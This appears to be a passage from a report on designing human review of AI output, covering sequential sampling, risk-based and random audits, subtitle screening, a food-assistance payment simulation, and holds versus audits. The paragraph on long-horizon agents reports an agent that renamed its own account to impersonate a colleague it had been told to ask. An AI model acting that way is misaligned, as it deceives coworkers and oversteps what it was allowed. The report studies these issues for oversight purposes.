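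Suppose an organisation would continue sampling at an error rate of 1% but return to full review at 3%. After each caption, the auditor updates a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as probable the results so far would be at 3% as at 1%. It starts at 1. An error multiplies it by 3, because errors are three times as common at 3%. A clean caption multiplies it by 97/99, or about 0.98.

If the auditor accepts a 5% risk of each mistake, the upper limit is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, and the lower limit is 1/19. The auditor returns to full review when the ratio reaches 19, continues sampling when it reaches 1/19, and otherwise checks another caption. The ratio reaches the lower limit after 145 clean captions in a row, or after 200 captions if one contains an error. Three errors close together are enough to return to full review, because 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which is above 19.

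The test takes about 290 captions on average if the true rate is 1% and 200 if it is 3%, by Wald's approximations. A fixed sample with the same two risks would need about 500. But the 5% risks again depend on the auditor detecting every error. If the true rate is 3% and the auditor detects 60% of errors, the visible rate is 1.8%. This is almost exactly the rate at which the evidence favours neither side, so the auditor would wrongly continue sampling about half the time instead of 5%.

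Dodge's plan determines which items to correct, while Wald's test only decides between two policies. An organisation could combine them by using the test to decide when to leave sampling. The combined plan would respond less to isolated errors but might take longer to respond to a burst.

### Choosing the riskiest output

Neither method uses anything known about a particular caption before someone reviews it. Software can often estimate which items are likely to be wrong, and reviewers can start with those. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) treats this as a choice of threshold. The system accepts documents with a confidence score above the threshold and sends the rest to a person. The organisation chooses the threshold that minimises the sum of three costs:

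- harm from errors in the documents it accepts automatically
- harm from errors that remain after human review
- the cost of the reviewers' time, weighted by how much the organisation wants to save it

The share sent for review also has to fit the reviewers' capacity. Counting the errors left after review is important because assuming perfect reviewers would overstate the value of review. The paper is theoretical and tests no reviewers.

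*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much selective review depends on a system's ability to identify its own doubtful cases. The researchers evaluated 16 AI agents on 750 clinical audit cases. A typical question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave an answer and a confidence level, and a policy determined which answers went to a clinician. The researchers chose the cheapest policy that met a reliability target, then tested it on other cases.

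OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. But reaching 76% reliability required human review of 39.2% of cases for GPT-5.4 and only 29.6% for Sonnet 5, presumably because Sonnet 5's confidence predicted its mistakes better than GPT-5.4's did.

An organisation that chose between these agents by accuracy alone would pick the one that needs more review. The target was only about three points above what either agent achieved alone, and no one worked under time pressure. If careful review took 30 seconds a caption, a system that sent 39% of its captions for review would need more than two reviewers per channel.

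### Why some review should stay random

*Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for teams of AI agents. A screening program passes most of their work and sends the rest to a language model for fuller review. The main risk is that the reviewer never sees the errors the screener passes.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 captions are wrong. The screener flags 8 of them and 5% of the correct ones, so the reviewer checks about 58 captions. If the reviewer catches 60% of the errors flagged, about five are found and about five remain, or 0.52% of the stream. Dodge's plan did worse with nearly three times as much review. But it is optimistic to assume that the screener flags 8 of the 10 errors, since speech recognisers' confidence scores picked out a smaller share in tests by Kuhn and colleagues.

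Suppose the software starts to confuse two politicians' names, and the screener never flags the mistake. If the error affects one caption in 500, it appears about 35 times a day on a channel that broadcasts around the clock. Reviewers who look only at flagged captions may never learn of it. If they also check a random 5% of the captions that the screener passes, they will see an average of 1.7 of these errors a day and catch about one.

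Reviewing a random share of the captions corrects very few errors directly, but it can reveal problems the screener misses, so that someone can fix the software or teach the screener to recognise them. The captions have to be chosen at random because reviewers who pick the ones that interest them may keep overlooking the same kinds of error. At 30 seconds each, checking 5% of this channel's captions would take about seven hours a day, so an organisation with one reviewer per shift might choose a smaller share and find new problems more slowly.

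### Screening every hour of subtitles

Software can check an entire stream using few resources if it looks for simple faults. *Using Generative-AI Speech-to-Text Output to Provide Automated Monitoring of Television Subtitles* (July 2026) describes a system that compares television subtitles with an automatic transcript of the programme. It looks for timing errors and missing words, and plots 24 hours of results on one chart so that a person can see where something went wrong.

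According to *DARCI Abstract*, a 2025 conference summary by the project's author, the screening found subtitles that left out around 40% of the spoken words. Others appeared up to 20 seconds early or 50 seconds late, and one programme had the subtitles for a different episode. A reviewer who checked a few random minutes of each day's output could easily miss these faults.

*IBC2025 Paper* says the method isn't fully accurate but directs attention to where faults occurred. A person still has to decide what the faults mean. A high share of missing words might mean that subtitles had failed for ten minutes, or that a subtitler had sensibly condensed a fast conversation. The published system is a proof of concept and doesn't measure how many serious errors it leads people to find. A subtitle with "fifty" instead of "fifteen" has the right timing and number of words, so neither measure would flag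 it.

### Flags and ordinary review together

A November 2026 simulation suggests that flags and ordinary review work better together than separately. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, modelled checks on US food-assistance payments before states issue them. States with payment error rates of 6% or more will soon have to pay part of the benefit costs. The study compared three ways of getting below that threshold in 27 jurisdictions (states and the District of Columbia):

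| Method | Jurisdictions below 6% |
|---|---|
| Staff search the cases that a statistical model ranks as riskiest | 25 |
| Staff check specific discrepancies that an AI system flags | 19 |
| Staff check the flags first, then search unflagged cases | 26 |

In the 25 jurisdictions where both methods worked, searching by risk alone typically cost about seven times as much as combining risk with flags. The AI system in the simulation could compare a payslip with the amount a caseworker had entered, but it couldn't detect income from a job the applicant never mentioned. In Massachusetts, staff who relied on flags alone ran out of detectable errors before reaching the target.

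The cost advantage depends on assumed performance, because nobody has tested such a system on real case files. In the model, checking a flag takes 5 minutes, 80% of flags are real errors, and staff correct 80% of those, or almost eight errors an hour. An ordinary search of one part of a case takes 10 minutes and works half the time, so staff can correct at most three parts an hour, even if every part contains an error. Chohlas-Wood tried alternative assumptions, and the combination remained cheaper in most jurisdictions under all of them. However, the number of jurisdictions that flags alone could bring below 6% ranged from 14 to 27, depending on which errors the AI could detect.

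The simulation used data from audits of randomly selected households, in which state auditors re-examine the files and re-interview people after payment. Those audits revealed the unreported income that an AI system would miss. If states audited only flagged cases, this kind of error could disappear from their records while the payments continued.

### When to audit and when to hold

An audit after release can prevent later errors, but it comes too late to stop the one it finds. If NHK had audited its Chinese subtitles every day, it might have found the first wrong island name and corrected the system before the broadcast on 10 February 2025. The value of an audit therefore depends on whether the error will recur and how quickly someone acts on the finding. An error that appears 35 times a day reaches viewers about 245 times before a weekly audit, compared with about 35 before a daily one.

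A *hold* keeps output from taking effect until someone has approved it, so even correct output has to wait. A simple comparison shows when this is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *h* the reviewer's hit rate, H the harm if it goes ahead, and *u* the share of that harm that a later correction could undo. If an audit would find the same errors, a hold is worth its extra cost when:

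p × h × H × (1 − u) > cost of waiting

Suppose that one in 200 of an agent's deletions is wrong, each wrong deletion does $10,000 of damage, and a reviewer catches 60% of them. If nobody can restore the files, holding deletions for review saves an average of $30 per deletion. If a backup can undo 95% of the damage, a hold saves only $1.50. If each hold costs $5 in waiting time, the organisation should hold deletions of files that have no backup and audit the others. In practice an audit covers only a sample, so a hold is worth more than the formula gives.

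Restoring an agent to an earlier state doesn't necessarily undo what it has done. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that had to ask Alex Turner, a colleague in a simulated company, for information. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", messaged a different colleague, and waited for 81 turns. Resetting the agent would have left the account renamed. The researchers also cite systems in which a restored agent can repeat a payment that already went through.

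In one study, an AI model annotated 95 failed runs from several agent systems. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough to recover in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would probably have followed again. Faults usually entered early, about 18% of the way through the run, and 72% of the runs contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure. A reviewer might therefore have been able to find the error when the run was held for approval, but only if the request included that earlier evidence. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved almost a quarter of unsafe requests even with the best display.

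The strongest candidates for a hold are actions that are both harmful and hard to reverse, such as payments to new recipients, publication of private data, and deletion without a backup. A voice agent can hold one statement, such as a medicine dose, by telling the caller that a person will confirm it, and then continue the conversation. Holding one live caption is harder because later captions must either appear before it or wait for it. If a wrong caption could cause serious harm, the broadcaster may need to delay the whole programme or have a person prepare the text in advance.

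The number of holds also has to fit the reviewers' capacity. If each hold takes 2 minutes to review, one person can handle at most 30 an hour, and the queue keeps growing if more arrive. Reviewers under pressure may start approving requests just to clear it. Even a manageable queue can cause harm when people urgently need the output. Chohlas-Wood warns that reviewing food assistance before payment could delay the aid.

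The organisation also has to decide what happens if nobody responds in time. It is usually safer to keep holding an unusual bank transfer, but a flood warning that might contain a wrong street name may be safer to release with a note that some details are unconfirmed.
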